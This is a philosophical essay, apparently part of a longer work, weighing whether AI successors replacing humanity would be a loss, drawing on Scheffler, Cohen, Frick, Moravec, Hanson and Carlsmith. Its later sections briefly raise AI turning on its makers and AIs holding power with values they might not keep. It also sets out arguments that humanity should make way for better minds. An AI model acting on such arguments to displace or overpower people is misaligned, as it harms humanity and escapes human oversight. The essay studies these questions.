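The survival of friends, children and communities also makes the future seem less foreign. A person who expects them to outlive her can imagine herself back among them, so the world after her death resembles "a party one had to leave early". Scheffler admits that death is just as final for someone others remember. But he sees no error in this comfort, since it doesn't depend on believing that one will be there.

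Scheffler also speculates about pleasures that seem not to depend on the future, such as reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal. People think of these as parts of a good life, and they may think of a good life as part of a chain of generations. If so, nobody can be sure what a good life would be for the last people, or whether there would be one.

An evolutionary biologist could easily explain why people want descendants who will survive them. Scheffler thinks this is irrelevant, partly because friends and communities can satisfy the desire as well as biological descendants can. He also argues that a desire can be genuine even if evolution explains it, just as people can really see even though evolution explains eyesight. This is a good reply to doubts about whether people have the desire, but it does not settle whether the desire deserves respect. Frankfurt suggests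 that the wish for the species to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection. Jaquet's argument about tribalism raises a similar doubt about the belief that activities really lose their value without a human future.

### Would people recover?

Wolf accepts that the news of humanity's end would be shattering at first, but she thinks people should eventually pull themselves together, because they could still learn, make beautiful things and help one another. Frankfurt thinks that whatever people value for its own sake would keep its value. A painter could find it enormously satisfying to paint a marvellous picture even if nobody would be around to see it after a month.

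Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that people can keep believing an activity is valuable without being motivated to do it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that the sea will swallow shortly after he dies, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a response to Scheffler. Creative work is hard, and most people do it partly for an audience. But Frankfurt would have no audience on the island, whereas the last generation would have one another for decades. Altshuler answers that the audience's approval has to continue, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a work was good or merely fashionable. This may be true of people who hope to write classics, but it seems much less true of people who sing in choirs.

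Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in the Boston Review in 2014, argues that Scheffler's view threatens to turn humanity into a Ponzi scheme. He first suggests that if people need humanity to have a future, they must also need that future to be good, since a future in which humans were docile food for aliens would be at least as demoralising as no future. The view then becomes that people can live valuable lives only if later people do too. But humanity will end someday, and the last generation will have no successors. On this view, the last generation will not live valuable lives, so neither will their parents, nor anyone before them.

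This argument works only if the dependence is total. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the value of each generation's lives depends on the value of the next generation's lives, and that the rest comes from things like friendship. The last generation then has 1 − *d* of the full value, and people *n* generations earlier have 1 − *d*ⁿ⁺¹. If *d* is a half, the last generation loses half the value of its lives, but people nine generations earlier lose about 0.1%. If *d* is 1, every generation loses all of it. Scheffler exempts enough from the conjecture to keep *d* below 1, so he can say that the end of humanity would be terrible for the last few generations and still hold that Alvy should do his homework.

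Johnston himself thinks *d* is much smaller than Scheffler supposes, because eating, conversation, music, raising children and making love bring a joy that doesn't depend on future people endorsing it. He thinks gratitude for what human lives had already contained might sustain even the last people.

### Whose survival do people care about?

Everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe, though we would be dismayed to learn that humanity was about to die out. Scheffler concludes from this contrast that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of everyone we love.

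Wolf and Frankfurt both object that Scheffler has found no hidden altruism, because if humanity's end would drain the value from my life, I have a selfish reason to hope that it doesn't happen. That reason may also extend only a few generations ahead, since that might be enough to keep my own projects going. Scheffler replies that it matters little whether we call this egoism, since people would still turn out to be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers.

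He also says he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person on earth. Kolodny suggested to him a variant without the loneliness, in which you either die sooner and humanity survives, or live to old age and humanity dies out when you die. Anyone who still chooses the earlier death cares about humanity's survival for some reason other than avoiding loneliness.

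Johnston points out that a condition of our valuing anything, such as the Big Bang, does not necessarily matter more to us than the things we value. He proposes a fairer comparison, in which the people you love are in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can free them, but humanity will then end once they have died natural deaths. Even this isn't quite fair, because the future people vastly outnumber your friends, and Johnston doesn't know how he would choose if the numbers were equal. Hiller also considers Scheffler's comparison fallacious. But a loyalist only needs future people to matter a good deal, even if less than her friends, and their being human to be important.

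Two of the critics explain the dismay in ways that would help her less than Scheffler's explanation does. Altshuler argues that people have always known they will die, and have chosen projects that suit mortals, such as ones that others can take over. A fair test would be to tell beings who had always been immortal that they were going to die, and their projects might well collapse too. He thinks people care about the collective afterlife largely because it offers a modest kind of personal survival. He draws on Derek Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in connections between mental states. Someone whose books or ideas go on shaping other people's thoughts keeps some of these connections after death.

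Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that human extinction could equally distress someone who did not care about preserving her values or feeling at home in the future. She might pity the last generation or think that a longer human history would contain more good. Cholbi also thinks Scheffler retreats in his reply to Shiffrin, who asks in the title of her commentary whether people want to preserve the things they value or valuing itself. If they want to preserve valuing, any creature that values things would satisfy that desire.

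### Four reasons to worry about the future

Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Utilitarians usually say that people should care about future generations because so much well-being is at stake. He thinks people have other reasons as well, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out in a review:

- **Interest:** many activities are worth less to the people who do them if humanity will not survive.
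- **Love:** many people love humanity, and those who love something do not want anyone to harm or destroy it.
- **Valuation:** people value beautiful singing, close friendships, hilarious jokes and acts of kindness, and all of these would disappear with humanity.
- **Reciprocity:** future people depend on the living for their existence, and the living depend on future people to give their activities a point.

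Greaves thinks these reasons are less independent of the utilitarian one than they look. The reasons of love and valuation mostly amount to the fact that people do care, which doesn't explain why they should. The reason of interest would be rather grotesque if it were selfish, because the selfish person would be thinking about her own everyday feelings when quadrillions of lives may be at stake. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading and says that people have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because those generations matter to them. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing new. On the reading she finds most charitable, future people simply matter, and decent people love humanity because they recognise this.

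That reading would be awkward for a loyalist, since successors with good lives would matter in the same way. Her position is safer if she relies on Metz (2016), *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*. Metz agrees that people reasonably care about humanity's future, but thinks the reason is their attachment to humanity. As he reads Scheffler's main account, the reason is what they contribute to humanity's future. People can contribute to the lives of AI successors as well as to human lives, but their attachment may be to humanity alone.

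### An infertile world with AI heirs

Suppose, then, that no more human children are on the way, but people have built conscious minds and raised some of them at home. These successors will finish the research, read the novels and remember the dead. Scheffler imagines a similar case in a footnote to his first lecture, in which a new species of non-human persons suddenly appears just as humanity is disappearing. People might want there to be persons of some kind, or humans in particular, or anyone who would share their values and carry on their traditions. He thinks that the survival of humans matters to people over and above the survival of their values. Non-human heirs might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that people would find them as good as human ones.

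The philosopher John Danaher is more enthusiastic. He argues that human-like lives continuing after we die are probably an important source of meaning, and that building artificial offspring is a plausible and possibly better way to provide them. Comparing the two views requires asking which losses the successors would make up for.

Surprisingly, cancer research would lose much of its point if AI successors replaced humanity. The successors could finish the research, but after the last human died, only animals would have the disease. The knowledge might interest the successors, but the researcher wanted to spare people pain. Projects whose results the successors could use would keep much more of their point. An engineer's earthquake-proof bridges would still carry traffic. The historian of the Bulgarian army would have as many readers as before, or possibly more, and a novelist would still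 have an audience.

Some things that people value would also survive better than others. Cajun cooking needs people who eat, whereas *Hamlet* needs only an audience that understands it, though it is not obvious that successors would. In the third lecture of his book, Scheffler argues that people's values depend on their having short lives with a beginning and an end. As Cholbi explains, he thinks that ideas such as loss, illness and risk would have no application to immortals. According to *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a reader's notes on Kolodny's commentary, Kolodny sees a tension here, because Scheffler thinks that people reasonably fear death even though they need it to live lives full of value. If Scheffler is right about immortality, successors who never aged or died might study *Hamlet* much as scholars study the rites of a vanished religion. Their makers could give them mortal lives, but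 would have trouble explaining to them why they had done so.

Traditions need people to carry them on, and Scheffler doesn't require these people to be relatives. A choirmaster with artificial pupils could see himself as a custodian, as his own teacher did. But Altshuler draws on Simone de Beauvoir's view that a person's projects are points of departure for other free people, who may build on them or ignore them. If engineers made successors that could not lose interest in choral music, its survival would be weaker evidence of the music's worth. Shulman and Bostrom think that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so it may be hard to tell when shaping successors stops being like an upbringing and starts guaranteeing that they will continue the tradition.

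Scheffler expects non-human heirs to fall short mainly because they would not make the future feel like a party one had to leave early. He is probably too pessimistic about successors whom people have raised. A woman who has brought up an artificial daughter can expect somebody who loves her to outlive her, whereas nobody has a relationship with a species that appears overnight. Someone without such ties would be worse off, and for her much would depend on how gradual the change was. Altshuler argues that if another culture replaced ours with no continuity between them, the result would closely resemble the doomsday scenario, whereas a slow merging of cultures would let people go on living meaningful lives. By that standard, successors who arrived in humanity's last decade would offer little comfort, but those who had lived with humans for two centuries could offer a great deal.

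AI successors could not restore the human chain of generations. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (Crocker 2021) quotes Scheffler's 2018 book as saying that the survival of humanity means a long line of human beings, each generation causing the next in familiar ways. Crocker tests this view with two stories. In one, aliens kidnap everyone in Kathmandu or Calgary and raise their descendants in complete ignorance of human culture. People might still love these descendants but would no longer share any projects with them. In the other, aliens crash-land among the last elderly humans of an infertile world and eagerly take up human culture. They argue about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one helps a man enlarge his collection of beer-bottle caps. The humans might still regret their extinction, but not nearly as much as they would have without the aliens.

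Crocker concludes that Scheffler's reasons of interest, valuation and reciprocity have more to do with culture than with human descent, and that whether artificial minds could satisfy them depends almost entirely on whether those minds are conscious. If he is right, and conscious successors took up human culture, only love of humanity would lose its object. That love is the attachment Metz describes and what Bennett called his unprincipled preference.

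How much of the despair would lift therefore depends on which explanation of it is correct. If people want their works and ideas to go on shaping other minds, as Altshuler thinks, AI readers would be enough, and he says that the afterlife need not be a human one. If they want the future to contain as much good as possible, they should be delighted with successors who live better than humans. Only people who love humanity itself would still grieve. We can't tell from the original scenarios how many people that is, because the asteroid and the infertility remove humanity and every other possible heir at the same time. A reader who finds *The Children of Men* unbearably bleak might be loyal to humans, or she might simply want somebody to be there.

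The size of the remaining loss also affects Shiller's premise that the harm to the living would be comparatively small. Scheffler doubts that the last generation would cope better if they grew up knowing what was coming, since they might lack confidence in their activities from the start, though he is thinking of people with no heirs at all.

Even a severe loss of this kind would affect only a few generations, and Shiller could weigh it against millions of years of better lives. Nobody would be left to feel it once the last human had died. A loyalist who thinks the world would still be worse after that must hold that human existence is valuable apart from anyone's need for it. In another footnote, Scheffler mentions an extreme version of this idea, that any future with humans is better than every future without them, and says he doesn't find it very plausible.

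## Keeping what exists when something better could replace it

Suppose the fellows of All Souls, an Oxford college with no undergraduates, could close it and spend the money on a new institute that would produce slightly better scholarship. Someone who wants the world to contain as much good scholarship as possible should welcome the plan. Many people would still regret losing that particular college, including some who have never visited Oxford. If their regret is reasonable, the end of humanity might be a real loss even if better minds took its place and no one was left who regretted it.

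The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, thinks such regret is reasonable. By "conservatism" he means a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of someone who would "happily replace a fine statue by a merely somewhat better one". Cohen thinks this person mistreats the first statue by valuing it only for the beauty it holds.

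Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, explains the idea with a harsher example from the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job would have reason to regret the exchange even if the new children were better in every way. For Cohen, this reason to keep what exists is not absolute, and people should resist improvements only within limits. Nebel notes that conservatives may disagree about its strength.

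### Valuing a thing for itself and valuing it as one's own

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. A person may value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. A historian in Brazil might want All Souls to survive because it is a remarkable college, while a fellow might also want this because it is *his* college. Cohen felt the second kind of attachment to an old pencil eraser, although he didn't think it especially valuable. Only the second kind is partiality, because it gives the fellow a reason that the historian lacks.

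People who want humanity to continue may value it because it is remarkable or because it is theirs. The first reason seems harder to call prejudice, since it doesn't depend on who is valuing humanity. But it also means weighing humanity against other remarkable things.

Cohen adds a third idea, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to master everything. One of his examples is a man who gradually replaces the parts of his body with artificial ones. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, thinks this idea is what justifies the bias. Someone who was always ready to exchange their spouse for a similar person with slightly better features would have trouble being happy. So it is good for people to become attached to what they have, and losing it then hurts them. This is a sensible account of why people keep old houses and friends. Applied to humanity,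 it gives a reason only as strong as people's attachment, so a generation that felt closer to its artificial children than to its species would have little reason to preserve the species.

Caring about a thing for its own sake doesn't always mean wanting to keep it. Nebel points out that people may care about a sandcastle or a chalk drawing without having any reason to make it last forever. Cohen himself makes exceptions for bonfires and shooting stars, which are meant to be brief. A supporter of replacement could say the same about species, since nearly all species that have ever lived are extinct. But a bonfire would lose some of its charm if it burned forever, whereas it is hard to see what humanity would lose by lasting another million years.

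Nebel proposes a different basis for conservatism. On his view, if something can fare well or badly and continuing to exist is good for it, people have reason to preserve it for its own sake. He is inclined to include ecosystems and works of art as well as people. If humanity also counts, peaceful replacement has a victim, even though every human lives out a good life. But it is hard to say what is good for humanity apart from what is good for humans. Finneron-Burns complains that philosophers who write about humanity's survival sometimes treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up.

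### Frick on the survival of humanity

Billions of people are going to die, many of them horribly, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, therefore asks why it matters so much that others will survive them. One common answer is that the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives. Another, from Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), is that humanity has final value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do, and that the right response to this value is to help humanity last.

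Someone who values the giant panda wants there to be pandas in a thousand years, but she doesn't mind that there are only a few thousand now or want to fill the Earth with them. Similarly, someone who loves opera may want people to keep writing operas without wanting as many as possible. If humanity is valuable in this way, people have a reason to keep it going, but no general reason to increase its numbers.

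Many people think that making existing people happy is good but that creating happy people is not good in itself, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. On this view, as on the equivalence views on extinction, nothing is obviously lost if everybody freely chooses not to have children. On Frick's account, the loss is humanity, which already exists.

Frick's view does not by itself refute Shiller's argument that humanity should make way for successors. Someone can deny that creating happy people is good in itself and still think that, if there is going to be a next generation, a happier one is better. But Frick's view gives the loyalist something to weigh against the successors' happiness, and successors could not supply it by copying human qualities, just as another animal with exactly the panda's habits would not save the panda.

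The philosopher John Broome has raised an objection to the intuition of neutrality, which Frick discusses. It causes trouble here too. Compare three worlds, where the numbers stand for well-being:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | Never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 |
| World 3 | 4 | 6 |

If adding Ben is neutral, World 2 is neither better nor worse than World 1. World 3 is better than World 2, since the same two people exist and Ben gains five units while Ann loses one. World 3 therefore can't be worse than World 1, because World 2 would then be worse than World 1 too. Yet Ann is worse off in World 3 than in World 1, and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Ben. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up the harm to Ann.

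Humanity can take Ann's place in this argument, and the successors Ben's. In World 1 only humans exist. In World 2 humans keep most of the Earth, and a few successors live modestly beside them. In World 3 humanity has died out and the same successors flourish with all the resources. Someone who thinks World 3 is better than World 2, and that adding successors is neutral, can't consistently say World 3 is worse than World 1. To call replacement worse, she must believe that the successors' gains would not make up for the end of humanity even if the successors already existed. That is a stronger claim than refusing to count the happiness of beings who might never be created.

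### How much better the successors must be

Cohen's statue is only slightly worse than the one that could replace it, but advocates of replacing humanity expect a much larger improvement. In Hong's example, digital minds get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, so a loyalist would have to give existing value more than a thousand times its ordinary weight to reject replacement. Someone who gave existing statues that much weight would refuse to trade one for nine hundred equally good new ones.

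Almost nobody thinks it right to kill one person so that nine hundred others can be born, which suggests that people value existing people over possible replacements. But the objection is mostly to killing, and peaceful replacement involves no killing.

Frick's view makes the comparison much less lopsided. If the number of happy lives doesn't matter in itself, we are comparing the value of two civilisations, as one might compare two languages or two schools of painting. The successors' civilisation may still be more valuable, perhaps because it has deeper science or no wars, but it would be odd to call it a thousand times more valuable on these grounds. A moderate bias towards what exists could then be enough to favour humanity, though probably not if the successors' art and science surpassed ours as ours surpass a chimpanzee's.

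The choice is also rarely between a future with only humans and one with only digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives humans 0.01 per cent of resources. If digital minds are a thousand times as efficient at turning resources into well-being, and well-being rises in proportion to resources, they could use that share to produce a tenth of the well-being that humans would get from all resources. Someone who valued humanity's survival at even a fifth of that all-human total would therefore keep the last human communities. So even a weak form of Cohen's principle counts strongly against total replacement.

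The case for keeping what exists is a much weaker objection to shrinking humanity to a small minority than to replacing it entirely. Someone who loves pandas may be satisfied if they survive in a few reserves. But All Souls College would hardly be the same institution if it were reduced to two fellows in a rented office, and humanity might similarly lose much of what makes it worth keeping if it no longer ran its own affairs.

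### Once the successors exist

By Shiller's argument, if the first successors could build still happier minds, they too should make way, and so should the minds that replaced them. Cohen's principle would protect whichever civilisation existed at the time, so its verdict changes as soon as successors with good lives exist, as the table shows.

| Situation | Existing value (Cohen) | Attachment (Quigley) | Greater well-being (Shiller) |
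|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans exist | Keep humanity | Keep humanity, as far as people are attached to it | Build successors and make way |
| Humans and successors live together | Keep both | Keep whatever either is attached to | Humanity should die out gradually |
| Only successors remain, and could build happier minds | Keep the successors | Keep them, as far as they are attached to their own civilisation | Successors should make way |
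| Only successors remain, and could bring humans back by giving up their own civilisation | Keep the successors | Bring humans back only if attachment to them is still strong | Keep the successors |

Before anyone builds successors, Cohen's principle favours humanity alone, and refusing to build them destroys nothing. Once both exist, it gives people the same kind of reason to keep the successors as to keep humanity going. A loyalist who relies on it would therefore do better to object before the successors are built. The principle also covers neglect, since humanity could end because nobody has children, just as a college can end because nobody applies to join it.

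The last row of the table is awkward for conservatives. Nebel imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts birthday parties for kindergartens and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that its fellows could immediately undo all this. A conservative should surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve the new one, if it has some value, and no reason to restore the old. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view favours a newly created thing over restoring its predecessor, and regarded this as a shortcoming.

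Quigley thinks conservatives should attribute the wish to restore lost things to attachment, which fades gradually after a loss. Successors who had grown up with human parents might long to bring humanity back from frozen embryos, but successors ten thousand years later might take only a scholarly interest in humanity. Attachment therefore gives some reason to restore humanity after its end, but not for long.

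A consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their results are, can explain some of Cohen's cases without his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. All Souls has existed since the fifteenth century, so a new institute could not match it simply by producing better scholarship. Humanity has an even longer history, but this advantage would not last, because successors who survived for a million years would have a longer history than humanity has now.

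### The reversal test

A simpler explanation of all these feelings is that people like what they are used to. In one study, researchers asked electricity customers in California to choose between combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had very reliable power, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3 per cent preferred the service they had, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs, and suggest a way to detect it.

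The reversal test's main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think the results would be bad overall. The test is to ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly *less* intelligent. If they say no to this as well, they imply that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Only a few points on a scale can be peaks like this, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humanity had landed on one. The objectors then need to explain their view, for example by pointing to the cost or risks of the change.

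Bostrom and Ord's second version is meant to take such costs into account. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people are today. Hardly anyone would add more poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher level is welcome then, there is a strong case for raising intelligence now, with no poison involved.

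We could apply the first test to replacement by using as the scale the line of minds from our distant ancestors through us to possible successors. A loyalist who doesn't want successors to replace humans presumably doesn't want to hand the Earth back to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, either. She seems to believe that the line peaks with her own species. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to raise its intelligence to the human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science, and might well have voted no.

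Under Cohen's principle, a loyalist can answer that there is reason to keep humanity because it exists and is valuable, even if it is not the best possible. But the tribe had the same kind of reason to stay as it was. If that reason should have prevailed, her own principle implies that it would have been better if humans had never existed. If the gain from humans evolving was large enough to outweigh it, a similar gain from successors could outweigh her reason for keeping humanity. She could reply that humanity is worth much more than *Australopithecus* was, and so has a stronger claim to be kept, though the successors might one day say the same about themselves.

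The second test is less damaging to her. Suppose that a disease makes nearly everyone infertile, and people build successors to keep civilisation going. A century later the disease is about to vanish. Few people would want to get rid of the successors to restore a purely human world. Bostrom and Ord's reasoning would suggest that it would have been good to build them even without the disease. But Cohen's principle also supports sparing the successors, because by then they exist. She can therefore consistently oppose building successors without the disease and oppose getting rid of them once they exist. The case supports living alongside successors more than it supports replacement. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the first test gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large, and few changes could be larger than replacing humanity.

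Cohen thought the test did not apply to his conservatism, because the test concerns beliefs about consequences and he was denying that only consequences matter. Nebel rejects this argument. He thinks conservatism does involve a status quo bias, but he defines that bias neutrally, as a tendency to prefer something because it is the present state of affairs, and argues that it is sometimes rational.

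In one of Nebel's examples, a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with nobody confused and every sign changed overnight. The fact that people now drive on the left does not seem to be a reason to refuse, because driving on the left, unlike a family, a culture or a great painting, is not valuable for its own sake. So a loyalist can't defend humanity just by saying that it is already here. She still needs to show that it is valuable for its own sake. Nebel also calls conservatism only a "partial" rescue for people who fail the reversal test, because the reason it gives them may be too weak to outweigh the benefits of change.

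Nebel thinks this reason can affect how good an outcome is, because a world may be better in one respect if people do what they have reason to do. On this view, replacement could be worse partly because people failed to preserve something valuable in their care. But that would not explain why it would be bad for humanity to die out in a disaster that nobody could have prevented.

### Whether aliens would have the same reason

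Frick's reason to preserve humanity applies to anyone who could help. If humanity has final value, Williams's visitors had a reason to preserve it, and the successors would too, just as humans have a reason to save the panda. McMahan's Martians, watching humanity die out peacefully, would have something to regret even if no human minded. This helps anyone who wants to argue that replacement would be worse, and not just that humans may resist it.

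But it is doubtful that this is loyalty. An Arsenal supporter is loyal because she backs Arsenal against teams that may be just as good. Someone who wanted all historic football clubs to survive would be a conservationist. If a disaster were about to destroy either humanity or an equally valuable alien civilisation, Frick's kind of reason would give humans no more reason to save humanity than to save the aliens. Someone who would save humanity without hesitation has a further reason, which is that humanity is hers.

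Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are of this further kind, and come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He accepts that there may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but expects impartial reasons to eventually favor extinction. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between a partial duty to live on and an impartial duty to end the species. Cohen's principle would soften this conflict by giving some impartial weight to living on, at least while humanity remained valuable.

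A thought experiment from O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) can help distinguish the conservationist from the loyalist. O'Brien compares two histories with no beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Neither history contains more of the thing, so anyone who prefers the second seems to think that destroying something valuable is bad in itself. Quigley is not sure that someone who saw no difference would be mistaken.

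Now suppose both histories contain a human civilisation and an equally happy artificial one. In the first, the artificial minds peacefully replace the humans, and in the second, the humans peacefully replace the artificial minds. Each history contains one replacement, so Cohen's principle gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who is horrified by the first but untroubled by the second is loyal to humanity, and needs a different defence of that loyalty.

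## AI successors as humanity's descendants

Scheffler observed that people don't regard the eventual death of everyone now alive as a catastrophe. One explanation is that their descendants will take their place. Someone horrified that artificial minds might replace humans assumes that these minds are not our descendants. If they are our descendants, loyalty to humanity might be a reason to welcome them.

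### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that humans pass on both genes and culture, and that culture still needs humans to maintain it, but machines do more of that work each year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass between generations of machines without human biology, and the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec compared the simple machines of his day to newborns who need constant parental care. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which he hoped that people could take pride in the machines when they called themselves our descendants.

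Moravec had little attachment to DNA. He wrote that when a person dies, her genes usually survive in her children and relatives, but much of what she has learned is lost. Someone who identifies with her mind more than her genes might therefore see a machine that inherited her knowledge as a closer heir than a distant cousin.

Moravec still holds this view at 77. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview, he says that no species lasts forever and that AI replacing humans would be an ordinary succession of generations and no sin, though he admits the children might turn on their parents. He also says he was wrong to expect that advanced AI would consist of modules that programmers would write, because neural networks develop their abilities from data. This makes the comparison with children a little better, since nobody programs a child's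 abilities either. Moravec adds that it also makes AI harder to control.

The comparison to children fits less well with the future in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), because few parents would plan to exploit their children and then be absorbed by them. In that future, taxes on robot companies pay for a "long, comfortable retirement" for humanity, and human voters deny robots the vote. Moravec expected few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Eventually, more powerful minds from space might absorb humans who stayed on Earth too long.

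### Hanson and Carlsmith on fear of our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are mistaking their own descendants for invaders. His argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
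3. People are giving AIs tendencies to value and express things like love, laughter, art and law, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build.
4. So AIs will pass on your genes, and are "literally our descendants".
5. Natural selection favours instincts to help descendants, even very strange ones, so hostility to AIs is an evolutionary mistake.

The conclusion that AIs are our descendants depends mostly on the unusual definition of genes. By that definition, a pianist who learned her art from Beethoven's sonatas is a descendant of Beethoven, who had no children. That is true in a way, but it would not give her a claim to his family's house. The last step of the argument has a different problem, because an evolutionary mistake need not be a moral one. Couples who choose not to have children make the same kind of mistake and do nothing wrong.

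Hanson also compares AIs to people who might one day live in space. Suppose someone wanted to ban leaving Earth because space is so big that the people living there would eventually dominate. Hanson thinks it could make sense to take Earth's side once both groups existed, but not before, when neither kind of descendant is a rival. This is a good reply to hostility towards AIs, but a loyalist may only want there to be humans, without being hostile to anyone.

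In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes some of the fear of AI to prejudice against metal minds and some to fear of change, which is worse because people don't know what future AIs will be like. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he adds that human values will change enormously even if nobody builds advanced AI. Human cultures are very malleable and have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, and he expects the technological and economic changes that drive cultural change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. A loyalist who objects that AI successors would have alien values therefore has to consider how alien her human descendants' values would be.

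In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses the same point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it becomes powerful. He replies that this reasoning applies to any descendants changed by training or selection, so it would also be a reason to prevent future generations of humans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson in his 2024 essays on otherness and control. He says that people worried about AI generally do care about the welfare of digital minds and don't object to minds made of silicon, but that some differences justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you are right to keep your babies away from him. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will share human values from the claim that they will be trained to fit into the human economy. He thinks Hanson also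 takes for granted that laws will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the power.

The peaceful scenario excludes these dangers, but another of Carlsmith's replies still applies. Suppose Hanson is right that human descendants will drift so far from us that we would find their world worthless even after careful reflection. Carlsmith thinks this would be a reason to steer the human future as well as the AI one, rather than to be relaxed about both.

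Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, and that beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had given them different values. He thinks the better question is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would have been glad of how our values turned out. Aristotle, for example, might have welcomed the abolition of slavery if someone had explained to him why slavery is wrong. Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling the values of later generations, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

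This is a good defence of caring about what future minds value, but it doesn't support loyalty to humans as such. Aristotle might, on reflection, have preferred kind artificial successors to cruel human ones.

### An AI model and a human born in 10,000 years

Someone might count as an heir because of upbringing, culture, values, or gratitude and memory, as well as descent. We can test these ties by comparing an AI model trained on human writing with a human born 10,000 years from now, about 400 generations away.

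| Tie to people alive today | AI model trained on human writing | Human born in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | People made it, but it has no biological ancestors | An unbroken line of parents |
| Upbringing | Living people chose what it learned and corrected it | Raised by people we will never meet |
| Culture | Knows our languages, books and jokes in detail | May know nothing of them |
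| Values | Can express many of ours, but might not keep them if it had power | Might differ greatly, within limits set by a human body and childhood |
| Gratitude or memory | Has extensive records of us, but its makers may have designed any gratitude | May have no idea who we were |

Descent is the only tie that clearly favours distant human descendants over AI successors, and for any one of us it is quite weak. After 400 generations, an ancestor has probably passed on no DNA to any particular descendant, so someone who cares about descent at this distance must care about the human line as a whole, not her own genes. Adoption shows that people can be heirs without descent, although adopted children are human and are usually adopted to join a family, not to succeed everyone in it.

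An AI model's upbringing is closer to us, but it isn't much like a childhood. A company may train a model mainly to benefit its customers, and can copy, retrain or delete it, whereas children eventually gain the right to refuse correction. Carlsmith notes that choosing which future people will exist is not brainwashing them, since they don't exist yet, but he thinks the way companies train AIs today raises a more serious worry about brainwashing. Successors raised in human homes for their own good, like those in the peaceful scenario, would have a much better claim to be our children.

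The descendant model is strongest on culture. In 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history, nobody will speak anything we would recognise as English. But a classicist may know more about Roman religion than most Romans did without worshipping Jupiter. To belong to human culture, AI successors would likewise have to take part in it, not just know about it.

Some people expect future humans to share more of our values than AIs would, and Hanson says they can't explain why. One explanation is that human descendants will probably still be born helpless, get hungry, love particular people and grow old. This limits how strange their values can become, but people with the same bodies have also practised slavery and human sacrifice. If later generations redesign their own bodies, the limits may loosen further. Shared values could therefore favour either human descendants or AI successors.

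Gratitude seems to matter least to whether AI successors count as humanity's descendants. An ungrateful daughter is still a daughter, and we rarely think about the farmers who domesticated wheat roughly 10,000 years ago, though we depend on them as much as any future human will depend on us. Being remembered may comfort the last generation of humans, but it doesn't affect whether their successors are their heirs.

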